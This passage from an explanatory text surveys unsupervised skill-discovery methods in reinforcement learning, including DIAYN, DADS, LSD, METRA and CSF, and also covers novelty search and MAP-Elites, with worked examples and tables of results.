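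Eysenbach and colleagues also scored the skills on the standard rewards, which the agent had never received. Some Hopper skills stood or hopped for the whole episode and scored at least 1,000, while others fell at once and scored below 100. HalfCheetah skills that ran in place, flopped or did backflips scored about −100, because the reward penalizes control effort and these skills didn't go anywhere. An untrained Ant that did nothing scored nearly 1,000 from the bonus for staying up, and no learned skill beat that by running forward. The wide range of scores is evidence that the skills differ, but it also means someone has to look through them to find the useful ones. The scores don't show whether the skills help an agent learn later tasks.

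On two simpler tasks, DIAYN found several solutions to each. Some skills balanced a pole on a cart by holding the cart still at different points along the track, and others did so while rolling the cart back and forth. In the hill-climbing task, some skills first backed up to gain speed, and others started forward, reversed and then went forward again.

### Keeping every skill in use

Variational Intrinsic Control could also learn p, the probability of choosing each option. Gregor and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three options, one leading to state 1 and two leading to state 2. If the agent chooses all three equally often, the mutual information is 0.64. If it chooses the option leading to state 1 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the mutual information rises to log 2 = 0.69, which correctly corresponds to two distinct results.

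The same adjustment does harm while the skills are still developing. For a given set of skills, the best p(z) is proportional to the exponential of the average of log q(z|s). A skill that the discriminator always recognises with a probability of 90% gets three times as many episodes as one it always recognises with a probability of 30%. The weaker skill gets less practice, falls further behind and then gets even fewer episodes. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, after the idea that the rich get richer.

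Eysenbach and colleagues tested the effect of learning p(z), the probability of choosing each skill, by adding it to their own method, DIAYN. The effective number of skills fell from 50 to about five. With p(z) fixed, it stayed at 50 by definition, because the algorithm kept choosing all the skills equally often. The experiment shows that learning p(z) caused the drop, but it doesn't directly compare DIAYN with Gregor and colleagues' earlier method. Gregor and colleagues had themselves kept the probabilities fixed in their grid experiment with 30 options.

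Fixing p(z) also prevents it from reflecting which options work from a given starting state. The learned probabilities in Variational Intrinsic Control can reflect this because they depend on that state. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* argues that fixing p(z) abandons part of the original reason for having options.

DIAYN differs from the earlier method in two other ways. Its discriminator uses every state instead of only the last one, so the agent gets feedback at every step. DIAYN also rewards the agent for acting randomly. Eysenbach and colleagues credit all three changes for extending the approach from grids to robots.

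### The best possible skills on a grid

*Diversity is All You Need* works out the best skills by hand for a simple environment, a square grid with N cells on each side and two skills. One optimal solution divides the grid in half, with one skill visiting the top half evenly and the other the bottom half. An observer can always tell from the state which skill is in use, so H(Z|S) is 0 and the mutual information between skills and states is log 2, the highest possible value for two skills.

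The main text calls an even division the unique optimum, but the proof shows only that it is one of the best solutions, and only when the objective ignores the randomness of actions. Dividing the grid into left and right halves works equally well. Two skills that each stay in a different corner would also do as well, because the mutual information depends on whether the skills overlap, not on how much of the grid they cover.

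The action term favours larger regions, because a skill can act randomly only if it has room to move. With this term, an even division is no longer exactly optimal, because each skill must avoid stepping across the border between the two halves and so can't choose freely among all four moves there. The loss is at most log(4)/(2N), or 0.09 on an 8-by-8 grid, and it shrinks as the grid grows. The loss is also smaller when the border is shorter, so the objective favours dividing two connected rooms at the doorway.

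Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) later proved a limit on what this kind of objective can find, in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. Using the same geometry of visit frequencies that explains why a flawed reward helps at first, they proved that every skill that maximises mutual information is the best policy for some state-dependent reward. But under a mild condition, the number of distinct skills can't exceed the number of states, while the number of policies that are best for some reward can grow exponentially. With three states and four actions, there could be up to 64 such policies but at most three skills, so adding more values of z would only produce duplicates.

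They also proved a more favourable result, that the average of the skills' visit frequencies is the best starting point for an unknown task if that task turns out to be the worst possible one. The proof assumes an idealised learner that can adjust its visit frequencies directly, which real algorithms can't do.

### DADS and predictable skills

DIAYN measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the skill. This mutual information can also be calculated as how much knowing the skill reduces uncertainty about the state. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) calls these the reverse and forward forms. They are equal in theory, but they lead to different algorithms because each requires a network to estimate a different quantity.

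Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, used the forward form in a method called DADS. They applied it to the next state s′, given the current state s:

I(s′;z|s) = H(s′|s) − H(s′|s,z)

H(s′|s) is large when the skills, taken together, lead to many different next states. H(s′|s,z) is small when the next state is easy to predict for someone who knows the skill. Instead of a discriminator, DADS trains a model q(s′|s,z) that predicts what each skill will do next. The reward compares this model's prediction for the current skill with its average prediction over L skills chosen at random:

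r = log [ q(s′|s,z) / average of q(s′|s,z_i) ]

Suppose there are four skills and the cheetah takes a running step. The model gives the observed next state a probability of 0.8 under the current skill and 0.1 under each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275) = 1.07. Now suppose the cheetah lands after a flip, which could end in many ways. The model gives the observed state a probability of only 0.2 under the flipping skill and 0.1 under each of the others. The average is 0.125, so the reward falls to 0.47.

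The learned skills were consistent with this. HalfCheetah again learned to run forward and backward with several gaits, but DADS discouraged flips because the landings were hard to predict. The Ant rarely turned over. The Humanoid, which falls easily, learned stable ways of walking in different directions. Sharma and colleagues also compared the Ant's paths under DADS and DIAYN, and found that repeated runs of the same skill stayed much closer together under DADS. For this comparison, they had both methods distinguish skills by the Ant's position alone, which brings in some human knowledge of what matters.

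DADS can also use a continuous z, such as two numbers between −1 and 1, instead of a fixed list of skills. When z changed gradually, so did the direction in which the ant walked. However, DADS only approximates how likely the next state is overall, by averaging over random skills. Its reward therefore no longer corresponds to a guaranteed lower bound on the mutual information, unlike DIAYN's.

The main advantage of DADS is that a planner can use its prediction model to choose skills for a task. Given a task reward, the planner proposes many sequences of skills, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and adjusts the proposals towards those with the highest predicted reward. The robot carries out the first skill for a few steps, and the planner then repeats the process from the robot's new state. Neither the policy nor the model needs further training.

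Planning with skills is much easier than planning with torques. When the task reward was sparse, Sharma and colleagues planned four skills ahead and held each one for 25 steps. Each skill was specified by two numbers, so the planner had to choose 8 numbers to cover 100 steps, compared with 800 if it had chosen the ant's eight torques separately at every step.

On a task where the ant had to walk to a given point, this approach beat a standard method that learns to predict the effects of individual actions, even when that method had trained on the same goal. It also worked with a sparse reward, given only near the goal. For goals up to about 20 metres away, it performed about as well with this reward as with a dense one. The comparison doesn't count the experience DADS needed to learn its skills beforehand. Leaving that out is reasonable if the robot will use the skills for many tasks, but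 less reasonable if it has only one.

### From robots to language models

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces skill discovery with DIAYN and DADS. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) calls maximising mutual information the typical approach for four-legged robots too.

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to language models. When a model makes several attempts at a problem, they are often nearly identical, so extra attempts add little. The researchers put a strategy number z in front of each problem and rewarded the model for answers that were much more likely under that strategy than under the average of all strategies. This reward is close to the one in DADS, but it doesn't need a separate prediction network because a language model already computes the probability of its own words. The researchers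 added it to the ordinary reward for correct answers.

On school mathematics problems, the method raised Qwen 2.5-7B's chance of getting at least one of several attempts right by 3.4% on average, without lowering the accuracy of a single attempt. Llama 3.1-8B also improved, but a smaller model that had already been trained for mathematical reasoning got worse.

Distinct strategies are useful here because the answers are easy to check and only one has to be right, whereas a robot's skills have no such check. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues that mutual information doesn't favour meaningful behaviour over any other motion an observer can distinguish. Its method adds a simple competitive game in which agents learn moves such as punching by playing against each other. It uses mutual information to sort those moves into skills that a human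 player can select.

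## Why do distinguishable skills often barely move, and what corrects this?

Suppose a robot on a line starts at 0 and has two equally likely skills, one that always ends at −0.01 m and one that always ends at +0.01 m. An observer can tell from the final position which skill the robot used, so the mutual information between skill and final position is log 2 ≈ 0.69. It is still 0.69 if the skills end at −10 m and +10 m instead. A method such as DIAYN, which rewards the robot only for making its skills recognisable, therefore gives no extra reward for travelling a thousand times as far.

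Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trace this to a basic property of mutual information. It doesn't change when someone rescales the states, or transforms them in any other way that can be undone:

I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z) for any invertible function f

Multiplying every position by 1,000 is one such function.

Noise gives the robot some reason to move. If its final positions vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, skills that aim for −0.01 m and +0.01 m overlap almost completely, and the mutual information between skill and final position is close to zero. Aiming for −0.3 m and +0.3 m raises it to nearly 0.69. Moving farther apart adds almost no reward, and in a simulator with little noise, a tiny distance can be enough to reach this limit.

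### Evidence that the skills stand still

The objective favours neither small nor large movements, but small ones are easier to learn. An agent can easily learn to hold a pose, which looks the same every time, while a gait takes long practice and varies from run to run, which makes the skill harder to recognise. Park and colleagues measured how far the simulated HalfCheetah and Ant ended up from their starting states, across all state dimensions and not only position. After training with DIAYN or DADS, both changed their state less than they did under a random policy. In another test, HalfCheetah had to use its skills to jump hurdles, and agents whose skills came from 2 million episodes of DIAYN or DADS did worse than those whose skills came from 500,000.

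The original DIAYN experiments did produce running cheetahs, which is compatible with these results. Mutual information can be high for running skills, but it can be just as high for a set of distinct poses. DADS learned to make ants walk partly because the researchers had it tell skills apart by position alone.

*Explore, Discover and Learn* found a second cause, the low reward for new states, which had already limited Variational Intrinsic Control. Even with perfect estimates of the probabilities involved, the reward is 0 in a state that no skill has visited, while in a familiar state it can be as high as log N, where N is the number of skills. In a maze of rooms joined by narrow openings, both forms of the mutual-information reward produced skills that mostly divided up the first room and reached no further than a policy with random weights.

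*Explore, Discover and Learn* addresses this problem by separating exploration from skill learning, while keeping mutual information as the objective. First, an exploration method collects states from across the environment. A network then divides those states among the skills, and a policy learns to reach the states assigned to each one. The skills spread across the maze, but only because the researchers gave the algorithm sample states from every room. The exploration method they had used in a simpler maze couldn't get through the narrow openings.

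*Direct then Diffuse* (Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2021) also keeps mutual information as its objective. Each skill takes the agent to a particular region, where the agent then moves randomly, and the algorithm joins the skills into a tree that grows to cover the environment.

### Rewarding distance directly

Seohong Park and various co-authors took a different route in three successive methods, which add distance to the objective itself. The first is Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery, or LSD. It starts from a mutual-information objective in which a skill z is a list of numbers instead of a label. A network φ turns each state into a list of the same length. Up to a constant, the objective for one episode is

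−½ ‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))‖²

where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. The agent scores best when the change in φ equals z.

For the robot on the line, let z be −1 for one skill and +1 for the other. If φ multiplies positions by 100, ending at ±0.01 m changes φ by ±1, which gives the best possible score of 0. If φ multiplies them by 0.1, ending at ±10 m gives the same score. The network can learn any scale, so the best possible score does not depend on how far the robot moves.

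Expanding the square leaves two parts that matter:

(φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))ᵀz − ½ ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)‖²

The notation aᵀb means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results. The first part rewards moving in the direction z, and the second penalises large changes in φ. LSD keeps only the first. On its own, that part would let the network inflate φ without limit, so LSD adds a constraint for every pair of states x and y:

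‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

Now φ can't exaggerate distances. Ending at ±0.01 m scores at most 0.01, and ending at ±10 m scores up to 10.

The total splits into a reward for each step, (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, where s′ is the next state. These rewards telescope like the terms in potential-based shaping, but LSD keeps the final value instead of setting it to zero, and the agent maximises that value.

When skills have separate labels, LSD gives them codes that average to zero, such as (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for two skills. Going to the same place under both skills then earns nothing overall. With the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the agent could run to the same distant spot under either skill and still earn a reward on average, because neither code contains a negative number.

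With LSD, the Ant learned to walk far from its starting point in almost every direction. Over eight training runs, LSD covered more ground with both the Ant and the Humanoid than all earlier methods in the comparison, including versions given hints about which coordinates mattered. With 16 separate skills, the Ant learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

But straight-line distance between states is a crude measure. In a simulated task called FetchPush, a robot arm faces an object on a table. The state includes the positions of the gripper and the object, and moving either one 20 cm counts as the same distance. The gripper is much easier to move, so LSD learned to move the arm around without moving the object. LSD did learn to control such objects in its original paper, but there the researchers had restricted its focus to the object.

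Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, replaced straight-line distance with a measure of how unusual a change is. Their method, CSD, trains a model to predict the next state under the agent's current skills. The model outputs an average μ and a spread Σ, and the distance is

d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

For a single number, this distance is the difference from the prediction divided by the standard deviation, then squared. Suppose the model predicts no movement on average, with a standard deviation of 2 cm per step for the gripper's position and 0.1 cm for the object's. Moving the gripper 2 cm gives a distance of (2/2)² = 1, while moving the object 2 cm gives (2/0.1)² = 400. Once the agent has learned to push the object and the object's standard deviation rises to 1 cm, the same push gives a distance of only 4. The reward for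 an easy skill therefore shrinks as the agent masters it, which makes harder skills relatively more rewarding.

This d can break the rules for a distance; for example, going from s to s′ may be rarer than going back. Park and colleagues proved that this does no harm. Imposing the constraint with any non-negative d has the same effect as imposing it with some smaller function that satisfies these rules, except that the smaller function may assign a distance of zero to two different states. CSD learned to push the object in many directions without any prior indication that the object mattered.

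### METRA and temporal distance

Straight-line distance between states is almost meaningless when the states are camera images. A change in lighting can alter every pixel, while a small robot crossing a room alters only a few. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) wanted a distance that doesn't depend on how the computer represents the state.

They began by changing the measure of dependence between skills and states. Mutual information compares two probability distributions. One pairs each state with the skill that led to it, and the other pairs states with skills at random. The comparison uses only the probabilities, not how far apart the states are. The Wasserstein dependency measure compares the same two distributions by asking how far, on average, someone would have to carry probability to turn one into the other:

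I_W(S;Z) = W( p(s,z), p(s)p(z) )

In the two-skill example, the real pairs are "left, −10" and "right, +10", each with probability one half. Random pairing gives four combinations, each with probability one quarter. To get from the first distribution to the second by moving states, half the probability has to travel 20 m, for an average of 10. When the skills end at ±0.01 m, the average is 0.01. (This assumes that changing the skill's label costs at least as much as moving the state.)

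Finding the cheapest way to carry probability is difficult in general, but a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives an equivalent problem that a neural network can work on:

I_W(S;Z) = max over f of { E[f(s,z)] for real pairs − E[f(s,z)] for random pairs }

The function f gives each pair a score, and the difference between two scores can't exceed the distance between the pairs. In the example, f could be position times z, with z = ±1. The average score is then 10 for real pairs and 0 for random pairs, so the difference is again 10.

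Three simplifications turn this into a reward:

1. The score becomes f(s,z) = φ(s)ᵀψ(z), with one network for states and another for skills. Each has its own limit on how fast it can change, which is not quite the same as limiting f.
2. Only the last state of the episode counts. The starting state doesn't depend on the skill, so subtracting φ(s_0) changes nothing, and φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) splits into one term per step.
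3. ψ(z) is set to z, and the skills average zero, so the part for random pairs vanishes.

The reward for each step is then

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

which is LSD's reward again. The difference lies in the constraint on φ. METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of time steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. Two points on either side of a wall may be 10 cm apart in space but 200 steps apart in time, and the number is the same whether the agent sees coordinates or pixels.

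Nobody has to calculate these distances. It is enough to require

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all states s and s′ that are one step apart

φ can change by at most 1 per step, so between two states it can change by at most the number of steps in the shortest route. If that route takes five steps, φ can change by at most 5.

Suppose the robot on the line can move 0.1 m per step. Reaching +10 m takes 100 steps, so that skill can earn up to 100. A position of +0.01 m is only one step from the start, so that skill can earn at most 1. Moving back and forth doesn't help either, because each step back cancels the reward for a step forward.

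The constraint also helps explain why METRA's agents tend to travel. An ant can swing a leg through its full range in a few steps, but crossing a large floor takes hundreds. If z has only two numbers, φ can capture only two ways of changing the state, and the changes that can take the most steps are those in the ant's position on the floor. Park and colleagues proved that a simplified linear version of METRA performs principal component analysis on temporal distances, which finds the few directions along which the states are most spread out.

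Training repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm picks a random skill z, runs the policy with it for a whole episode and stores the result.
2. It updates φ to increase (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz on stored steps, minus a penalty for changes larger than 1.
3. It raises the weight of that penalty, λ, if φ is breaking the constraint, and lowers it otherwise.
4. Soft actor-critic updates the policy to earn more of the reward r.

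After training, the agent can also use φ to move toward a goal g without further learning. It sets z to the direction of φ(g) − φ(s), where s is its current state, which picks the skill that should lead to g.

### What METRA learned

Park and colleagues tested METRA against 11 earlier methods in five environments, with eight training runs for most comparisons. The Ant and HalfCheetah received observations as lists of numbers, while a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received only 64-by-64-pixel colour images.

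METRA was the only method that learned to travel in various directions with the image-based quadruped and humanoid. LSD worked with the Ant and HalfCheetah but not with images, as its reliance on straight-line distance would suggest. Methods that only seek new states, without learning skills, failed to cover the floor even with the Ant, probably because the Ant has so many combinations of joint angles to try. For the four walking and running bodies, the coverage score counted only locations on the floor or along the track, which suits a method that tends to spread its skills over position. In the kitchen, the score counted completed tasks, and several exploration methods also did well.

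The paper lists several limits. The distance between two values of φ is the same in both directions, even when travel between the states takes longer one way than the other. If a robot can drop from a ledge in 5 steps but needs 500 to climb back, φ can separate the two states by at most 5. Setting ψ(z) to z also means that each skill moves φ in a straight line, which may exclude some behaviours. METRA used its data inefficiently, with only one network update for every 16 steps of experience on the quadruped and humanoid. The experiments included no video games and assumed that the environment's rules stay fixed and that the agent can see everything relevant.

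### Mutual information with one term removed

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argued in *Can a MISL Fly?* that the older framework of mutual information skill learning (MISL) can explain the success of METRA, which had seemed to show that researchers should give up mutual information. They built a simpler method to test this explanation.

Their first point is that METRA enforces its constraint on φ only on average. In theory, φ may change by at most 1 between any two adjacent states, but METRA uses a single penalty weight λ for all pairs. After 20 million steps of training on the Ant, the average squared change was 0.9884, with individual values spread around it. So the distances that φ learns are not strictly bounded by temporal distance.

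They then showed that METRA trains φ in nearly the same way as contrastive learning, a common technique for learning from unlabelled data. A contrastive objective makes the change φ(s′) − φ(s) similar to the skill that produced it and dissimilar to random skills. METRA's penalty approximates the part of this objective that involves random skills. The contrastive objective is also a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. When they replaced METRA's objective for φ with the contrastive one, the Ant covered just as much ground.

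The policy's reward is different. The full contrastive bound would give each step

(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz − log E[ exp( (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz′ ) ]

where the average is over random skills z′. METRA's reward contains only the first part. A case with two skills, z = ±1, shows how much this matters. Let m be the change in φ in the direction of the current skill.

| Change m | METRA's reward | Reward with both parts |
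|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.566 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.691 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.693 |

The second part, which Zheng and colleagues call an anti-exploration term, brings back the ceiling of log 2. Without it, a larger movement always earns more reward under the current φ. This is probably why METRA works even though its constraint holds only on average. The network may later rescale φ, but at every stage of training the policy still gets more reward by moving further.

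The paper also introduces contrastive successor features (CSF), a method that trains φ with the contrastive objective and so needs no λ. CSF also drops the anti-exploration term from the policy's reward. The remaining reward is a product of φ's change and z, so CSF can learn to predict the total future change in φ as a list of numbers and multiply it by z, instead of predicting the total reward directly. Over ten training runs in each of six environments, CSF did about as well as METRA overall, with each method ahead on some tasks.

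But CSF failed to discover skills when the team restored the anti-exploration term so that the policy maximised mutual information alone. It also failed when they replaced the product (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz with other ways of scoring how well a transition matches a skill. The experiments therefore support using mutual information to train φ, but not using it as the policy's entire reward.

### Skills that drift or depend on position

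METRA and CSF both reuse old experience, and both give the policy the full state. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, July 2026), by a different group, identified a problem with each choice.

The first problem is that a skill's meaning changes during training. Early on, z = (1, 0) might send a humanoid east. As φ and the policy change, the same z might send it north, but the stored episodes of it moving east are still labeled (1, 0). The algorithm then learns from contradictory examples, and updating the networks more often on the same data makes this worse.

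The second problem appears when the robot starts somewhere new. During training, every episode began at the same point, and the policy's input included the robot's coordinates. When researchers moved a METRA humanoid to another starting point, the same skill sent it along a different path. The standard HalfCheetah task avoids this by leaving the body's position out of the policy's input.

The GenDa method corrects the labels by replacing each episode's intended skill with the direction in which φ actually changed. If an episode changed φ by (3, 4), its new label is (0.6, 0.8). If φ mapped every episode to the same direction, all the labels would be trivially correct, so the objective includes another term that pushes the labels of different episodes apart. The policy learns from a mixture of original labels, whole-episode labels and labels for shorter stretches.

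To stop the policy from relying on position, GenDa gives it a compressed version of the state, ℓ, instead of the state itself. The compression maximises

I(ℓ;s) − I(ℓ;φ(s))

so ℓ keeps information about the state except for what φ already contains. Since φ mostly encodes where the robot is, ℓ mostly encodes its posture.

Park and colleagues then froze the skills and trained a second controller to reach a goal by choosing one of them every 25 steps. The table shows the average success rate over four training runs.

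| Body | Numbers in the state | Task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 70 | Usual start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid | 70 | Random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Humanoid | 70 | Hard maze | 1% | 0% | 41% |
| Quadruped | 81 | Usual start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
| Quadruped | 81 | Random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Quadruped | 81 | Hard maze | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Dog | 226 | Usual start | 1% | 1% | 55% |
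| Dog | 226 | Random start | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Dog | 226 | Hard maze | 0% | 0% | 35% |

On the quadruped, METRA did slightly better than GenDa from the usual start but almost always failed from a random one, so skills that cover a lot of ground in training may not work from other starting points. The dog has 226 state dimensions and 38 action dimensions, and the earlier methods learned almost nothing useful with it. GenDa also needed less experience. After 2 million steps of skill learning instead of 10 million, its humanoid still reached the goal 73% of the time from the usual start and 77% from a random one.

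Removing each component separately confirmed that they do different jobs. Without relabelling, the quadruped was slow to learn any skills. Without the compressed state, it covered plenty of ground but struggled from random starts. Compression helped only partly with image inputs. On unseen floors of a single colour, the quadruped kept 81% of its coverage with compression and 41% without it. On floors with unfamiliar colour gradients, it kept 62% with compression and 23% without it.

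### Distance or information?

The plain mutual-information reward still fails to produce wide-ranging skills, both in METRA's experiments and in those of Zheng and colleagues. The dispute is about which theory explains why the fix works.

Two findings support mutual information as the objective. Contrastive learning can replace METRA's distance constraint without any loss, and that constraint never quite held in practice. However, CSF works only with part of the mutual-information bound removed, and only if it scores a transition by the change in φ along z, a formula LSD introduced as a reward specifically to make agents travel further. *Explore, Discover and Learn* produces skills that spread out while still maximising mutual information, but it fixes in advance which states the skills must cover, so the preference for wide coverage comes from that choice rather than from mutual information.

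METRA and CSF score about the same on most tasks and both fail on the dog, so performance doesn't settle the question. A difference might show up in environments with a lot of randomness. Zheng and colleagues argue that mutual information works well in such environments, whereas a minimum number of steps is harder to interpret when the same action can have many outcomes. They say they haven't tested random, partly hidden environments with many objects.

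Neither theory implies that skills that move further are more useful. *COLLIE* keeps METRA's constraint but multiplies the reward by a weight based on people's labels of good and bad states, because skills that spread evenly can lead a robot into hazards. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their distance objective favours large movements and makes it harder to learn the small, precise ones needed to handle objects.

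## Can searching for novelty or coverage replace a reward?

Skill discovery trains a set of behaviours to differ from one another. An older approach records what the search has already tried and rewards whatever differs most from that record. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, applied it to a simulated robot in a maze. Their algorithm, novelty search, solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. When they instead rewarded the robot for getting close to the goal and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, it succeeded in only 3 of 40.

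### How novelty search works

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm keeps a population of policies, runs each one for an episode and scores it. It then makes slightly altered copies of the high-scoring policies and discards the low-scoring ones. The score, called fitness, usually measures success at the task. Lehman and Stanley replaced it with a measure of novelty and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

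The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises what a policy did during its episode. In the maze, the descriptor was the position where the robot ended up. An archive keeps past policies that were highly novel when they first appeared. The novelty of a new policy x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μ_k, among the archive and the current population:

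ρ(x) = (1/k) × [ dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k) ]

For the maze, dist was the squared distance between two robots' end positions. Suppose k is 3 and a robot stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest neighbours. Its novelty is (4 + 9 + 16) / 3, or about 9.7. Another robot stops in an empty corridor that is 20, 25 and 30 units from its nearest neighbours. Its novelty is about 642, so the algorithm makes copies of it. Once three robots in the archive have stopped within 2 units of that spot, stopping there again scores at most 4.

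### Why the objective misled the search

The robot had six sensors that measured its distance to the walls and a rough compass that pointed to the goal. In the runs with an objective, fitness was a constant minus the straight-line distance to the goal at the end of the episode. Lehman and Stanley built two mazes with dead ends close to the goal and gave each method up to 250,000 evaluations per run. As a check, they also ran the algorithm with random scores.

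| What the score measured | Medium maze solved | Average evaluations, medium maze | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random score) | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than scoring robots at random. If a dead end stops 20 units from the goal, while the correct route first leads to a point 100 units away, a robot that starts along the correct route scores worse than one stuck in the dead end, so the algorithm discards it. Novelty search also sends robots into the dead end, but after a few visits, robots that end up there get low scores.

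A better objective, such as distance measured along the corridors, might also have worked. That distance would fall steadily on the correct route, but the designer would already have to know the way through the maze to calculate it. Novelty search needed the goal only as a stopping condition.

In the second, harder experiment, a two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds, using only a ground-contact sensor on each foot. The descriptor was the position of its centre of mass at each second, or 30 numbers in all. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when fitness was the squared distance travelled. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the distance-based fitness.

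Distance is a misleading objective here because an untrained robot can increase it by falling forward. Swinging its legs back and forth brings the robot closer to walking, but at first may make it fall sooner. More than 40% of the distance-rewarded runs produced a robot that took fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a repeating gait. Four metres in 15 seconds is still slow. Lehman and Stanley deliberately left out the usual aids, such as enforced symmetry, so novelty search beat a bare distance reward rather than a carefully shaped one.

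*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes that, in general, the more ambitious an objective is, the less its gradient helps in reaching it. The maze supports this only for problems where progress requires moving away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley don't consider novelty search better in general, and suggest using it to find a rough solution, then refining that solution with an objective.

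### Too many ways to be new

A robot can keep finding new behaviours that are useless. Mouret and Clune (2015) write in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that novelty search does not work well when the space of behaviours is very large.

Lehman and Stanley had tested one version of this objection. They recorded the maze robot's position 200 times per episode, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed. They offer two reasons. Walls and physics limit what a robot can do, however many numbers describe its behaviour. Their algorithm also starts with small networks and adds connections over time, so it tends to try simple behaviours before chaotic ones.

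But with two of the maze's outer walls removed, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. The robot could now wander into the empty space outside, where every new stopping point counted as novel but the robot learned nothing about the maze. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, with 2 successes in 100. Together, the two tests suggest that an unlimited supply of easy, useless novelty harms the search much more than a long descriptor, which does little harm in itself.

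Removing information from the descriptor can also hurt. When the maze was divided into a four-by-four grid, the algorithm could distinguish only 16 end positions and needed about three times as many evaluations. When the descriptor was the robot's distance from the goal, the algorithm succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different corridors could have the same descriptor. The designer therefore puts a good deal of knowledge about the task into the choice of descriptor.

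### MAP-Elites keeps the best of each kind

Novelty search has no preference between a smooth walk and a stagger with the same descriptor. MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Mouret and Clune describe, keeps whichever performs better. The designer chooses a descriptor with a few dimensions and divides each dimension into intervals, which produces a grid of cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It creates some random policies, runs them and puts each in the cell that matches its descriptor.
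2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the policy inside.
3. It runs the copy and records its descriptor and its performance.
4. If the matching cell is empty or holds a worse policy, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy.
5. It returns to step 2.

Suppose the grid sorts walking robots by how often each foot touches the ground, and performance is speed. A new gait that moves at 0.2 metres per second replaces one in the same cell that moves at 0.15, even if a gait in another cell reaches 0.5. If the cell is empty, even a gait that moves at 0.01 metres per second is kept. A slow gait can therefore survive and later produce a fast one in another cell. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together found better solutions for each cell than searching each one separately.

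MAP-Elites still needs a designer to supply a performance measure for comparing policies within each cell. The designer no longer has to decide whether hopping is better than shuffling, but still has to define what makes one hop better than another. If the performance measure were constant, the algorithm would keep the first policy to reach each cell, however badly it moved.

*Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim of quality-diversity methods as finding a large collection of diverse solutions that all perform well.

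### A robot that recovers from a broken leg

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known use of MAP-Elites, which was to find gaits for a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Each gait depended on 36 numbers that set the rhythm and size of each joint's movement. The descriptor was the fraction of time each leg touched the ground, with five possible values per leg, so the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Performance was walking speed. After 40 million evaluations in simulation, about 13,000 cells held a gait.

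The team then damaged the real robot. It could not diagnose the damage, but it could measure its own speed, and it used the simulated speeds as first guesses. It tried a promising gait, then used the measured speed to correct its guesses for that gait and similar ones. Suppose the guess for a gait is 0.30 metres per second, but the robot reaches only 0.06, an error of −0.24. Ignoring sensor noise, a gait with a similarity of 0.5 to the first gets half of that correction, so a guess of 0.28 becomes 0.16. The guess for a very different gait hardly changes. The robot chose each new test by balancing high predicted speed against uncertainty. It stopped when a measured speed exceeded 90% of the best speed it still predicted for any gait.

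The table compares the resulting gaits with a standard gait designed by hand. The adapted speeds are medians over 40 tests for each condition.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Adapted gait (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
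| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

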